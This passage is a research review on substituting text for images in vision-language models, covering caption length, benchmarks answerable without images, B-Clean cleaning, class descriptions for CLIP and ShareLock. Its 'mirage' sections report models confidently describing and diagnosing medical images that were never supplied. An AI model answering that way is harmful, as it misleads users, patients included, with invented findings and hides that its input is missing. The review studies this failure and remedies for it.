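Longer descriptions improve accuracy at first, but the gains then become much smaller. In *CaptionQA*, descriptions of more than 300 words raised accuracy by an average of 34 points over captions of about 20 words. Asking for a "very long" description added roughly another 150 words but only 0.35 points.

Telling the models what to cover lowered accuracy. One prompt listed all the kinds of information that questions in a domain might concern, such as colour, orientation and distance. It produced the longest descriptions, but average accuracy was 10.8 points lower than with the "very long" prompt. Models tended to write a few words for each item on the list. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90% to 72%.

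Ntinou and colleagues also found little benefit from length. When they doubled the amount of text their smaller search model could read, from 256 to 512 tokens, its accuracy on a standard test stayed at about 69%. The list of objects helped more, since accuracy was 66% without it. The search model condenses each description into a single vector, so it may lose some details that the text includes.

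Training can make a model's captions more complete. Jia and colleagues used each caption as a search query and rewarded the captioner when the retrieved images resembled both each other and the original. After this training on about 6,500 photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions covered 76% of the objects in a set of reference descriptions, up from 56%. The captions also supported correct answers to 44% of questions about relations between objects, up from 24% but still less than half. The training used no new human labels, which suggests that the model could already perceive much of this information but left it out of its captions.

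A describer that is given the question can do better still, because it can look for the relevant detail and include it. GPT-5's 98% accuracy from the images suggests how well this could work, since each answer is a short description. But when the description is the answer, the describer has done all the visual work and the text-only reader just copies the result. Having the question also can't make up for poor perception. Gemini was given the question when it compared the textured, rotated shapes, and it was still wrong 42% of the time.

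A description is often written before anyone knows what question it will need to answer. A robot may explore a building in the morning and be asked in the afternoon where it passed a blue hat with a pink bow. In *RAVEN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared a robot memory made of captions with one that stores images and finds them by their visual embeddings, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer the questions in both cases. In real buildings, 92% of answers were correct with the image memory and 77% with the captions, although with only 21 questions the difference is about three answers. On 157 questions in simulated buildings, the scores were 80% with the image memory and 55% with the captions.

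The image memory has an advantage because the model can inspect the stored pictures again after it receives the question, but this helps only if the model can use them. When Qwen3-VL-32B replaced Gemini in the real buildings, it scored 30% with the images and 29% with the captions.

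## Correct answers when no image is given

Tests that replace an image with text measure how often a model answers questions about the image correctly. But a model can sometimes answer correctly without the image or a description of it, because the question contains enough clues.

An exam question might describe a 64-year-old who has smoked for 40 years, has lost weight and is coughing up blood, then ask whether the chest X-ray shows a lung mass, a broken collarbone, a swallowed coin or nothing unusual. The history suggests a mass. A broken collarbone or a swallowed coin doesn't fit it, and examiners seldom write such a detailed history for someone whose X-ray is normal. A model that picks the mass from the history alone will probably be right, but it would give the same answer whatever the X-ray showed.

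Researchers began measuring how well models answer visual questions without the image early on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, note that the 2015 VQA dataset included scores for models given only the questions. They also note that on Visual7W, models given only the question and answer options were competitive with models that also received the image.

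### Knowledge and patterns in the test

Brown and colleagues separate what a model already knows from patterns in a particular test. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video without seeing it because most refrigerators are about the same height. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, one test pattern is that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them.

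To measure how much such patterns reveal about the answers, the researchers trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of a test's questions and answers, then scored it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until they had scored every question. The training raised the model's score from 25% to 43% on VSI-Bench and from 47% to 60% on CV-Bench.

On MMMU, a collection of university-level questions, the training made almost no difference. But GPT-4o answered 52% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by relying on what it already knew.

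### Describing images that do not exist

Models can also describe a missing image in detail. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a description a mirage if the model expresses no doubt and does not mention that the image is missing. The paper tests for mirages with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, sent to models with no image attached. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 checked each response for signs of uncertainty or mention of the missing image. Leading models of late 2025 produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

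When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and both gave anatomical details that would justify the answer. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate. In a separate test, the researchers used a prompt that falsely stated there was one attachment. They asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, and diseases came up more often than normal findings and refusals combined.

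The wording of the prompt strongly affects these rates. When prompts also told models to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces used in the study, but mentioning an attachment removed this difference. The Phantom-0 rates therefore don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter mirages.

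### How much of a score survives

Besides describing missing images, models can often answer questions about them correctly. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a report from Microsoft Research, found that leading models often get medical benchmark questions right with the images removed. Asadi and colleagues later measured the effect with four leading models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. They used the same prompts with and without the images, and did not tell the models when the images were missing. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

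This percentage is the mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

The score does not subtract what a model would get by chance. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly with images and 45% without. Its mirage score is 45/60, or 75%. Random guessing would give 25%, and taking that away from both figures leaves

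$$\frac{45 - 25}{60 - 25} = \frac{20}{35} \approx 57\%$$

The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, because the study used its yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of about 71%.

The study gives enough detail to subtract chance from the mirage scores of three models on three benchmarks. The table shows each score before and after this correction, assuming five options per question for MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases), and four for MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU).

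| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71% → 57% | 67% → 52% | 63% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% → 57% | 75% → 64% | 73% → 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% → 25% | 49% → 31% | 55% → 35% |

The average falls from 63% to 47%. That is still high, especially on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

In Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of MicroVQA correctly without the images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points. These figures don't support their statement that every model got more of its accuracy without images than the images added. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks, so a high score with images need not come from being good at guessing.

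### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for weak questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on the same three benchmarks, and its accuracy was lower on all of them than when it got no such warning. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23, worse in five and equally well in two.

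The researchers suggest that a model uses hidden patterns when it answers as if there were an image, but not when it is told to guess. The experiment can't establish this, because the added instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to give a reason for its answer, and any change to a prompt can affect accuracy. It is safer to conclude that asking a model to guess can miss questions that it would otherwise answer correctly without the image.

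Some of the hidden patterns may be specific to each benchmark. When given no images, Gemini 3 Pro did better if the prompt named the benchmark the questions came from. Its training data may have included those questions or similar ones.

### A chest X-ray expert that never received an X-ray

The most striking result in the study involves a text-only model. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without receiving the X-rays. More than a third of the questions test whether a model can tell that a finding is absent.

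Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions and answers with the images removed. The model ranked first on the held-out test, ahead of much larger models that received the X-rays. It also scored more than ten points higher than radiologists on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-3B nine months before ReXVQA came out, so the questions are unlikely to have been in its original training data.

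Pal and colleagues tested three radiology residents (doctors still in specialist training) on 200 cases, and the residents scored 66%, 70% and 77%. They had not studied 100,000 questions in the same style, so the result is very weak evidence about who reads X-rays better. But it is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away many of the answers. One possible reason is that GPT-4o invented three wrong options for every question, and invented findings may differ from real ones in ways that a model can learn.

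### Does it also happen when the image is there?

A model that can answer without an image might ignore the image even when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They could not directly observe whether a model had used an image, so they compared its responses with and without one. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said, when given no image, that it could not answer.

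The researchers also reworded each question in four ways, because a small change in wording sometimes changed the label. This gave them pairs of responses to nearly the same question about the same image, one with each label. They trained linear probes on these pairs to identify the label from the models' internal vectors at successive layers. Depending on the benchmark, the probes were correct 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier that received only the words of the responses scored between 45% and 67%, and did worse than the probes in every comparison. The internal vectors therefore seem to contain some information about the label beyond the choice of words, though often not much.

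Another probe, which used the difference between a model's internal vectors with and without the image, scored as high as 97%. This score is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on how similar the two responses are. Responses in nearly the same words would tend to produce similar vectors, whatever the reason for the similarity.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In some cases, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In others, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. As part of their evidence, they measured how much a question's wording raises the probability of the right answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the wording raised that probability on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but lowered it on average on VQA-RAD, so mirages on VQA-RAD would need another explanation.

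If the proposal is right, removing questions that give away their answers would fix only the first kind of mirage. But the researchers call it a hypothesis, and they did not change the internal vectors to see whether the answers changed.

### Why training allows a model to ignore images

Ordinary training gives a vision-language model an image and a question, and rewards it for assigning a high probability to the right answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much a model loses under this procedure if it ignores the image entirely. With A for the answer, V for the image and Q for the question, the best model that ignores images falls short of the best possible model by

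$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

The information an image adds about the answer, once the question is known, can be measured in bits. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions with a certain wording, and the image always determines the answer. The image then adds 0.47 bits per question. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely, it would add a full bit. When the answers in a training set are easy to predict from the questions, a model gains little by learning to use the images.

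This kind of training penalises a model only very lightly for ignoring useful images. Ahmed and colleagues argue that because the model starts with well-developed language abilities, it can improve faster by relying on the text. Ordinary training also includes no missing or mismatched images, so a model is never rewarded for declining to answer.

One of their experiments fits this account well. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B further training on questions with the right images, then tested it with blank and wrong images. After the training, it answered as though the image supported the question in 96% of these tests, up from 45%. Its accuracy with the right images also rose, from 49% to 56%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen progress. The training might have taught the model a general habit of always answering, rather than to ignore images in particular.

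The proposed remedy is to train models to decline to answer when they don't have the right image. The first stage teaches the model to match each question with its own image. The second stage presents each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind, and teaches the model to answer only when the image is right. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. A comparison with human judgments suggests that the automated judge counted too many responses as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

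After the training, models also decline to answer more often when they have the right image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 4% to 25% of questions across four runs, compared with 3% before the training. Another model did so for 44% in one run. Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest to detect. Qwen still produced mirages for 24% of them, compared with 0.4% of blank images.

### How much the image adds

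Before that experiment, Ahmed and colleagues ran five models on about 4,750 questions from ten collections, with and without the images. The table shows average accuracy for six of the collections.

| Collection | Without images | With images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.012 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
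| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.773 |

The image matters most for questions about documents, because nobody can work out the total on an unseen invoice from general knowledge. Most of these questions also have no answer options, which makes a correct guess less likely.

A small gain doesn't prove that the image is irrelevant. The models in this comparison had to keep their answers short, and some answers were cut off. Their gain on MedXpertQA-MM was 0.012, but the three models in the study by Asadi and colleagues gained between 17 and 40 points from the images when they had room to reason. The images evidently contained useful information that the models in this comparison failed to use.

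### When a score without pixels counts

A high score without pixels is evidence of visual understanding only if the text contained information about the particular image. A description of an airport from above does, even if the person who wrote it did most of the recognising, but a question with four answer options usually doesn't. A model that answers correctly from the question and options alone may know a lot about what smokers' X-rays tend to show, but it hasn't understood anything about the specific X-ray in the question.

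The text-only classification experiments are fairly well protected against this problem. The question is the same for every photograph, so without the tags or the description, a model could do no better than pick the most common category. Tests in which each question has its own wording and options are more vulnerable, so they need a comparison in which the model receives the question without the image or its description.

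Another control is to supply the wrong evidence. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests models with the right image, an unrelated image, and a blank image or random noise. Researchers can test descriptions the same way. If a model keeps its answer when given the description of a different image, it probably wasn't using the description. Blank images alone are too easy a test. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen to decline only on blank images, it stopped producing mirages for those but still produced them for 92% of wrong images of the same kind.

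The VQA v2 dataset controls for this by pairing each question with two similar images for which the correct answers differ. A model that relies on the wording alone will give the same answer twice and be wrong at least once. A dataset like this takes more work to build, and it doesn't rule out shortcuts that involve the image, such as guessing from the background.

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for existing benchmarks. Each model first answers every question without the images. The researchers then remove any question that at least one model got right, and compare the models on the rest with the images restored. An optional step, which they did not use here, also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer. The table shows accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

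| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on the first two benchmarks, though by small margins. On MMMU-Pro, the new gap between them is about five questions.

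B-Clean removes questions that models answer correctly by luck, along with questions that give away their answers. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). The procedure removed 74% to 77%, so luck can't explain all the removals. But luck becomes a bigger problem as more models are compared. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models, it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% that random guessing would have flagged.

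The cleaned benchmark is also biased against the models used to clean it, because it keeps only questions that they got wrong without the images. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1 got only 15% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where guessing would give about 20%. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the new scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models not used in the cleaning.

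Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with the most predictable answers. For comparison, they also removed the same number at random, a check that B-Clean lacks. For a model trained on similar questions, removing the predictable ones widened the gap between its scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. The wider gap therefore came from which questions they removed, but the model still scored 32% without the video.

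## Descriptions in place of training images

A classifier can learn a category from a class description, which is text about how the category generally looks, instead of from training photographs. It still receives the pixels of each photograph it has to classify. Similarly, someone who reads that a moongate is a circular opening in a garden wall will probably recognise the first one they see.

### From a list of features to a score

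In 2022, two research groups combined CLIP with class descriptions from GPT-3, a text-only language model. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 to list useful features for recognising each category in a photo. They put each feature into a phrase with the category's name, such as "hen, which has a beak", and CLIP's text encoder turned the phrases into embeddings. To classify a photograph x, the system embeds it with CLIP's image encoder, measures its cosine similarity to every phrase and averages the results for each category c:

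$$s(c, x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|} \sum_{d \in D(c)} \cos\big(T(d), I(x)\big)$$

D(c) is the set of phrases for category c, T(d) is the embedding of phrase d, and I(x) is the embedding of photograph x. The system picks the category with the highest score.

Suppose the photograph shows a lemon and there are only two categories. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Category | Similarity to each phrase | Average |
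|---|---|---|
| Lemon | has pointed ends 0.31, has pitted skin 0.29, is yellow 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tennis ball | is yellow-green 0.29, has a fuzzy surface 0.21, has a curved white line 0.22 | 0.24 |

The system answers "lemon". With the names alone, it might have answered "tennis ball", because "a photo of a tennis ball" scored 0.27 and "a photo of a lemon" scored 0.26. The separate similarities also help explain the answer, since they show that the photograph fits a tennis ball's colour but not its surface.

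With a large CLIP model, Menon and Vondrick's descriptions raised accuracy on ImageNet to 75.0%, from 71.6% with category names alone. Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *What does a platypus look like?*, reached 76.7% by having GPT-3 write 50 sentences about each category, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes". However, CLIP's developers had written 80 templates for ImageNet, such as "a black and white photo of the ...", and averaging over these gives 75.5% without any description. Compared with that result, Pratt and colleagues' sentences improved accuracy by just over one point, while Menon and Vondrick's descriptions reduced it by half a point.

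Descriptions are most obviously useful for categories newer than CLIP. Menon and Vondrick added a few photographs of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and of the word game Wordle to a collection of 50,000 images. CLIP was trained before the blockage and before Wordle's release. With descriptions, the system ranked all the new photographs among its top ten matches. With names alone, it found none of the Wordle images and only one photograph of the ship, which showed the name on the hull.

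GPT-3 also made mistakes. It described a Vespa scooter as a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian.

### The random-word objection

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced GPT-3's features with nonsense, so the phrase for a waffle might end in "foot loud" or a string of random characters. Across eight image collections, one CLIP model averaged 57.3% with names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's features and 58.57% with the nonsense. With two other CLIP models, GPT-3's features led the nonsense by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

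Nonsense can help because every phrase still contains the word "waffle". Any single wording shifts the embedding a little in a random direction, and averaging over 30 wordings cancels much of this shift. Roth and colleagues also tried scoring each category by its best-matching phrase instead of the average, and accuracy fell. This method should have worked well if the content of the descriptions mattered most.

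In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) tested the descriptions' content directly by removing the names. The table shows the percentage of photographs that CLIP classified correctly.

| Text for each category | ImageNet | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 61.9% | 51.7% | 62.8% |
| Descriptions without the name | 11.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
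| Descriptions assigned to categories at random | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The descriptions contain information, since they do far better than randomly assigned ones on ImageNet. But most of the accuracy comes from the class name.

Selecting descriptions more carefully makes their content more useful. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues used labelled photographs to find descriptions that CLIP matched to one category but not to its closest alternatives. When the final comparison used these descriptions without category names, accuracy rose to 50.1% on ImageNet and 41.5% on birds. However, CLIP had already used the names to narrow the options to three, so a random choice could have been right up to a third of the time.

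A fairer comparison uses the category name once and adds descriptions that don't contain it. On birds, unselected descriptions raised accuracy by only 0.1 points over the name alone, while five selected descriptions per category raised it by 2.1. So the descriptions' content can help, but in this study it helped noticeably only after the researchers used photographs to find which descriptions worked for CLIP.

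Newer models also perform better with category names. Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a photograph and descriptions of every category, and asked it to pick the best match. Removing the names lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 35.0% on 200 species of bird and from 77.1% to 27.1% on aircraft, but only from 90.1% to 80.2% on food. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 48.5% on birds without the names. Guessing would score 0.5% on birds, so both models can match many photographs to the right description without a name.

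Yet the descriptions came partly from images. A vision-language model described ten photographs of each category, and a language model combined the results. In a test with a smaller model and no names, these descriptions gave 30.6% on birds, compared with 22.3% for an earlier set drawn from the internet.

### Words compared with training photographs

*Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*, by Kim, Bae and Kim (2025), lets us compare written descriptions with the training photographs they are meant to replace. All the results in the table use CLIP's embeddings of the test photographs, and the columns differ only in how the system learned the categories.

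| Collection | Names | Class descriptions | Training photographs | Photographs, then descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 80.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| Pets | 81.1% | 88.7% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| Birds | 38.5% | 53.2% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Flowers | 58.7% | 69.1% | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| Textures | 43.1% | 49.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Satellite images | 30.8% | 39.1% | 94.3% | 96.0% |

Descriptions come within about three points of training photographs for food and pets, but trail by 27 points for flowers and 55 for satellite images. CLIP's image embeddings evidently contain enough information to tell the satellite images apart, because a simple classifier trained on those embeddings is right 94% of the time. The words just don't lead CLIP to that information. (The 38.5% for bird names is much lower than the 52% or so that other studies report for a CLIP model of the same size, so the gain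 from descriptions on birds is probably much smaller than it looks here.)

The descriptions in this study went through an unusual selection process. GPT-3.5 listed the visible parts of each category and summarised what Wikipedia said about them. The researchers then trained an image network and estimated how much learning from a training photograph i helped it classify another photograph v:

$$\text{influence}(i, v) = \sum_j \eta_j \, \nabla L(w_j, i) \cdot \nabla L(w_j, v)$$

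Here L is the network's error, w_j its parameters at a saved point in training, and η_j the size of the training step at that point. The influence is positive when changes that reduce the error on i also reduce the error on v. Kim and colleagues added the influence to CLIP's similarity between photograph i and a description, averaged the sum over photographs, and kept the ten highest-scoring descriptions for each category.

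The influence term does not depend on the description, so it adds the same amount to every candidate. It can affect the choice only by determining which photographs enter the average. The selected descriptions beat the best of four earlier sets on six of nine collections, each time by less than 0.6 points. The selection also needs labelled photographs, which the descriptions are meant to replace.

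The last column of the table shows a different use for descriptions. The researchers first trained a classifier on photographs, and training it further on the embeddings of the descriptions raised its accuracy on all nine collections. On birds, the four earlier sets of descriptions gave accuracies between 73.7% and 75.0%, so most of the gain there did not depend on the new selection method.

More capable language models have brought modest improvements. *microCLIP* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's descriptions give higher average accuracy than GPT-3's. In *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), descriptions from GPT-5.4 improved results on several of nine collections but performed about the same overall as the template "A photo of a ...". A better description helps little if CLIP can't match its details to an image.

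### Text instructions as examples

Vision-language models can also learn a category from labelled photographs in the prompt, but these take up a lot of space. *Instruction Distillation* (Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury, 2026) replaced photographs of about 550 tokens each with written instructions of about 95 tokens. Before testing, a vision-language model wrote an instruction for each training photograph, covering the category's general appearance, how it differs from similar categories, and a common confusion to avoid. For each test photograph, CLIP found the most similar training photographs, and the model received their instructions and category names along with the test photograph.

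With about 1,500 tokens per question, the small model Gemma 3 averaged 75.9% across seven collections with ten instructions and 56.3% with one full-size photograph. But three compressed photographs used fewer tokens than the ten instructions and scored 74.0%, so most of the 20-point gap came from having only one example.

With about 3,300 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher with five photographs (81.2%) than with 25 instructions (79.7%). The gap was wider on flowers (94.7% against 87.5%). Jindal and colleagues point out that features of flowers such as petal geometry are easy to see but hard to put into words. A mix of five photographs and three instructions did best overall, at 82.2%.

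Each instruction came with a category name, so a model could do fairly well by choosing the most frequent name, but this can't fully explain the results. On pets, ten instructions written from individual photographs gave 85.5%, while one standard instruction per breed gave 65.7%. The difference also shows how much the instructions depended on the photographs, since the standard instruction was the version closest to an ordinary class description.

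### Training on captions and testing on images

Text can replace images in training for tasks other than classification. Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022), in *I can't believe there's no images!*, trained a system to write captions without using images during that training. CLIP's text encoder turned a caption into a vector, and a language model learned to produce a caption from the vector. For testing, they replaced the text vector with one that CLIP's image encoder computed from a photograph. If CLIP gives a photograph and its caption similar vectors, the language model should be able to use either.

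The average cosine similarity between a photograph and its own caption was only 0.26, lower than the average of 0.35 between two unrelated captions. CLIP's training requires only that a photograph be closer to its own caption than to other captions, so image vectors and text vectors can still form separate clusters. This matters less for classification, where the system compares one photograph with many texts and uses only the ranking. But when a language model trained on text vectors is given image vectors, they come from a region its training did not cover.

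Gu and colleagues dealt with this gap by adding random noise to the text vectors during training, which spread them out and made the language model less sensitive to small differences. With one training caption per image, noise raised the score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people, from 16.4 to 80.5. With several, the system reached 95.3, compared with 113.2 for a version trained on images. Noise did not help with answering questions about images, where the text-trained version scored 59.6% and the image-trained one 65.4%.

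People had written those training captions while looking at photographs. In another experiment, the language model GPT-J wrote the captions instead, and the best CIDEr score was 78.9. Its prompt still contained real captions as examples, along with keywords chosen to match how often words occur in them.

### Teaching CLIP a new object

Barbano, Molinaro and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Modalities with Natural Language Supervision*, used a description to change CLIP itself. To teach it what a moongate is, they had Llama 3 describe one without naming it. The description included the phrase "a perfectly circular archway built from uniformly cut stones or bricks". They then started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until CLIP's embedding of the image closely matched its embedding of the description. After making ten such images, they added the name to the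 description and trained CLIP's image encoder to match the images to this new text.

The researchers tested a small CLIP model on ten photographs of moongates. It recognised none before the training and six afterwards, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. With larger training steps, it recognised all ten, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 50.4%. A larger CLIP model improved from 32% to 100% at recognising tonometers, which measure pressure inside the eye, and lost less than a percentage point on ImageNet. ViLT, a model with a different design, never learned to recognise a moongate.

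The best step size varied between objects and models, so a developer with no photographs of the new object would have trouble choosing one. The percentages are also rough because there were so few test photographs.

### What the encoder already knows

Barbano and colleagues state that the vision encoder must already have learned basic features such as shapes and colours, an assumption that applies to all the methods so far. CLIP had already learned from its training pairs to connect words like "circular" and "stone" with patterns of pixels, so the description only had to specify which combination of features to look for.

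A text-only model can supply useful descriptions. GPT-3 had not received an image of the Ever Given, but its description helped CLIP find the ship. These experiments don't show that text can teach a system what "circular" looks like, because in every case the system had already learned that from images. Including the category's name makes the results depend even more on images, since CLIP may have learned what a hen looks like from thousands of captioned photographs.

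### ShareLock and the number of pairs

In *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) built a system called ShareLock from the text-only Llama 3 and DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions. They kept both models frozen and used CLIP's contrastive method to train only a small network that maps Llama's text embeddings into DINOv2's embedding space. The table compares the results with those of CLIP models trained on different numbers of image-text pairs.

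| System | Image-text pairs | ImageNet | Pets | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLock | 563,000 | 51.5% | 33.0% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| ShareLock | 8.5 million | 62.0% | 71.3% | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| CLIP, trained on a small dataset | 12 million | 41.6% | 64.2% | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| Original CLIP | 400 million | 68.4% | 89.0% | 64.7% | 24.4% |

ShareLock does well on ImageNet with few pairs but poorly at telling apart models of car and aircraft, where small details matter. Much of its lead over the smaller CLIP comes from DINOv2. A system that combined DINOv2 with a BERT text encoder trained on the same pairs scored 44.5% on ImageNet with 563,000 pairs and 59.9% with 8.5 million. Using Llama instead of BERT therefore added seven points with the smaller dataset but only two with the larger one.

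*When Language Models Start to See*, a short summary of this research, states that stronger language models need far less image-text training to perform well. The paper's main comparison instead uses the same 2.8 million pairs for every language model. ShareLock scored 44.3% on ImageNet with frozen BERT, 54.5% with Llama 3 and 56.4% with Gemma 2. The paper's other results support the summary's claim. With Llama and only 563,000 pairs, ShareLock scored 51.5%, which beat its frozen BERT score with a fifth of the data, although the smaller dataset also had a more balanced range of subjects.

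*Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models* (2024) also found that ShareLock improved with a stronger language model. It reports better results from adapting the vision side as well, but Ruthardt and colleagues found that this lowered ImageNet accuracy.

A larger text encoder does not necessarily help if it has to learn everything from image-text pairs. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) tested 30 combinations of vision and text encoders, trained from scratch on each of two datasets. For most vision encoders, accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point, then fell because larger text encoders overfitted the training pairs. Llama's advantage in ShareLock therefore probably comes from what it learned from text, not simply from its size.

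Ruthardt and colleagues provide more direct evidence of this. They trained a simpler converter on one group of categories and tested it on others absent from its training. When they replaced the category names with arbitrary codes, the system averaged 4.5% across four collections, close to chance. With names, it scored 14.2% using BERT, 39.8% using Llama 3 and 42.8% using Gemma 2. Gemma reached 45.0% with encyclopedia-style articles written by Llama about the categories. Across language models, these scores correlated at 0.77 with results on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

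Suppose the training categories include lions and house cats but not leopards. The converter can place leopards correctly only if the language model, which learned from text alone, relates "leopard" to "lion" and "cat" roughly as DINOv2 relates their photographs. These relations may not need to be precise, however. The information that a leopard is a large cat rules out most other options, even if the model has learned nothing about spots.

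## Whether language models and vision models organise the world alike

ShareLock relies on a resemblance between the ways Llama and DINOv2 organise categories. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that such resemblances will grow as models improve, because neural networks that learn from different kinds of data, with different goals, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, images and text are both shadows of the same things.

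### Why different data might lead to the same result

The theoretical argument concerns an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption. The models in this world learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that the best such model gives two observations a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

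$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose a lemon appears in 1% of moments, a lime in 1%, and both together in 0.2%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of moments. They therefore appear together 20 times as often as chance predicts, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3. Each event has its own image and its own caption, so counting images gives the same ratio as counting captions. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities without sharing any data.

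Huh and colleagues give three reasons real models might move in this direction. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best ones, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They acknowledge that the mathematical argument fails when images and text contain different information. A photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech, for example. In such cases, they expect agreement to rise only as far as the shared information allows.

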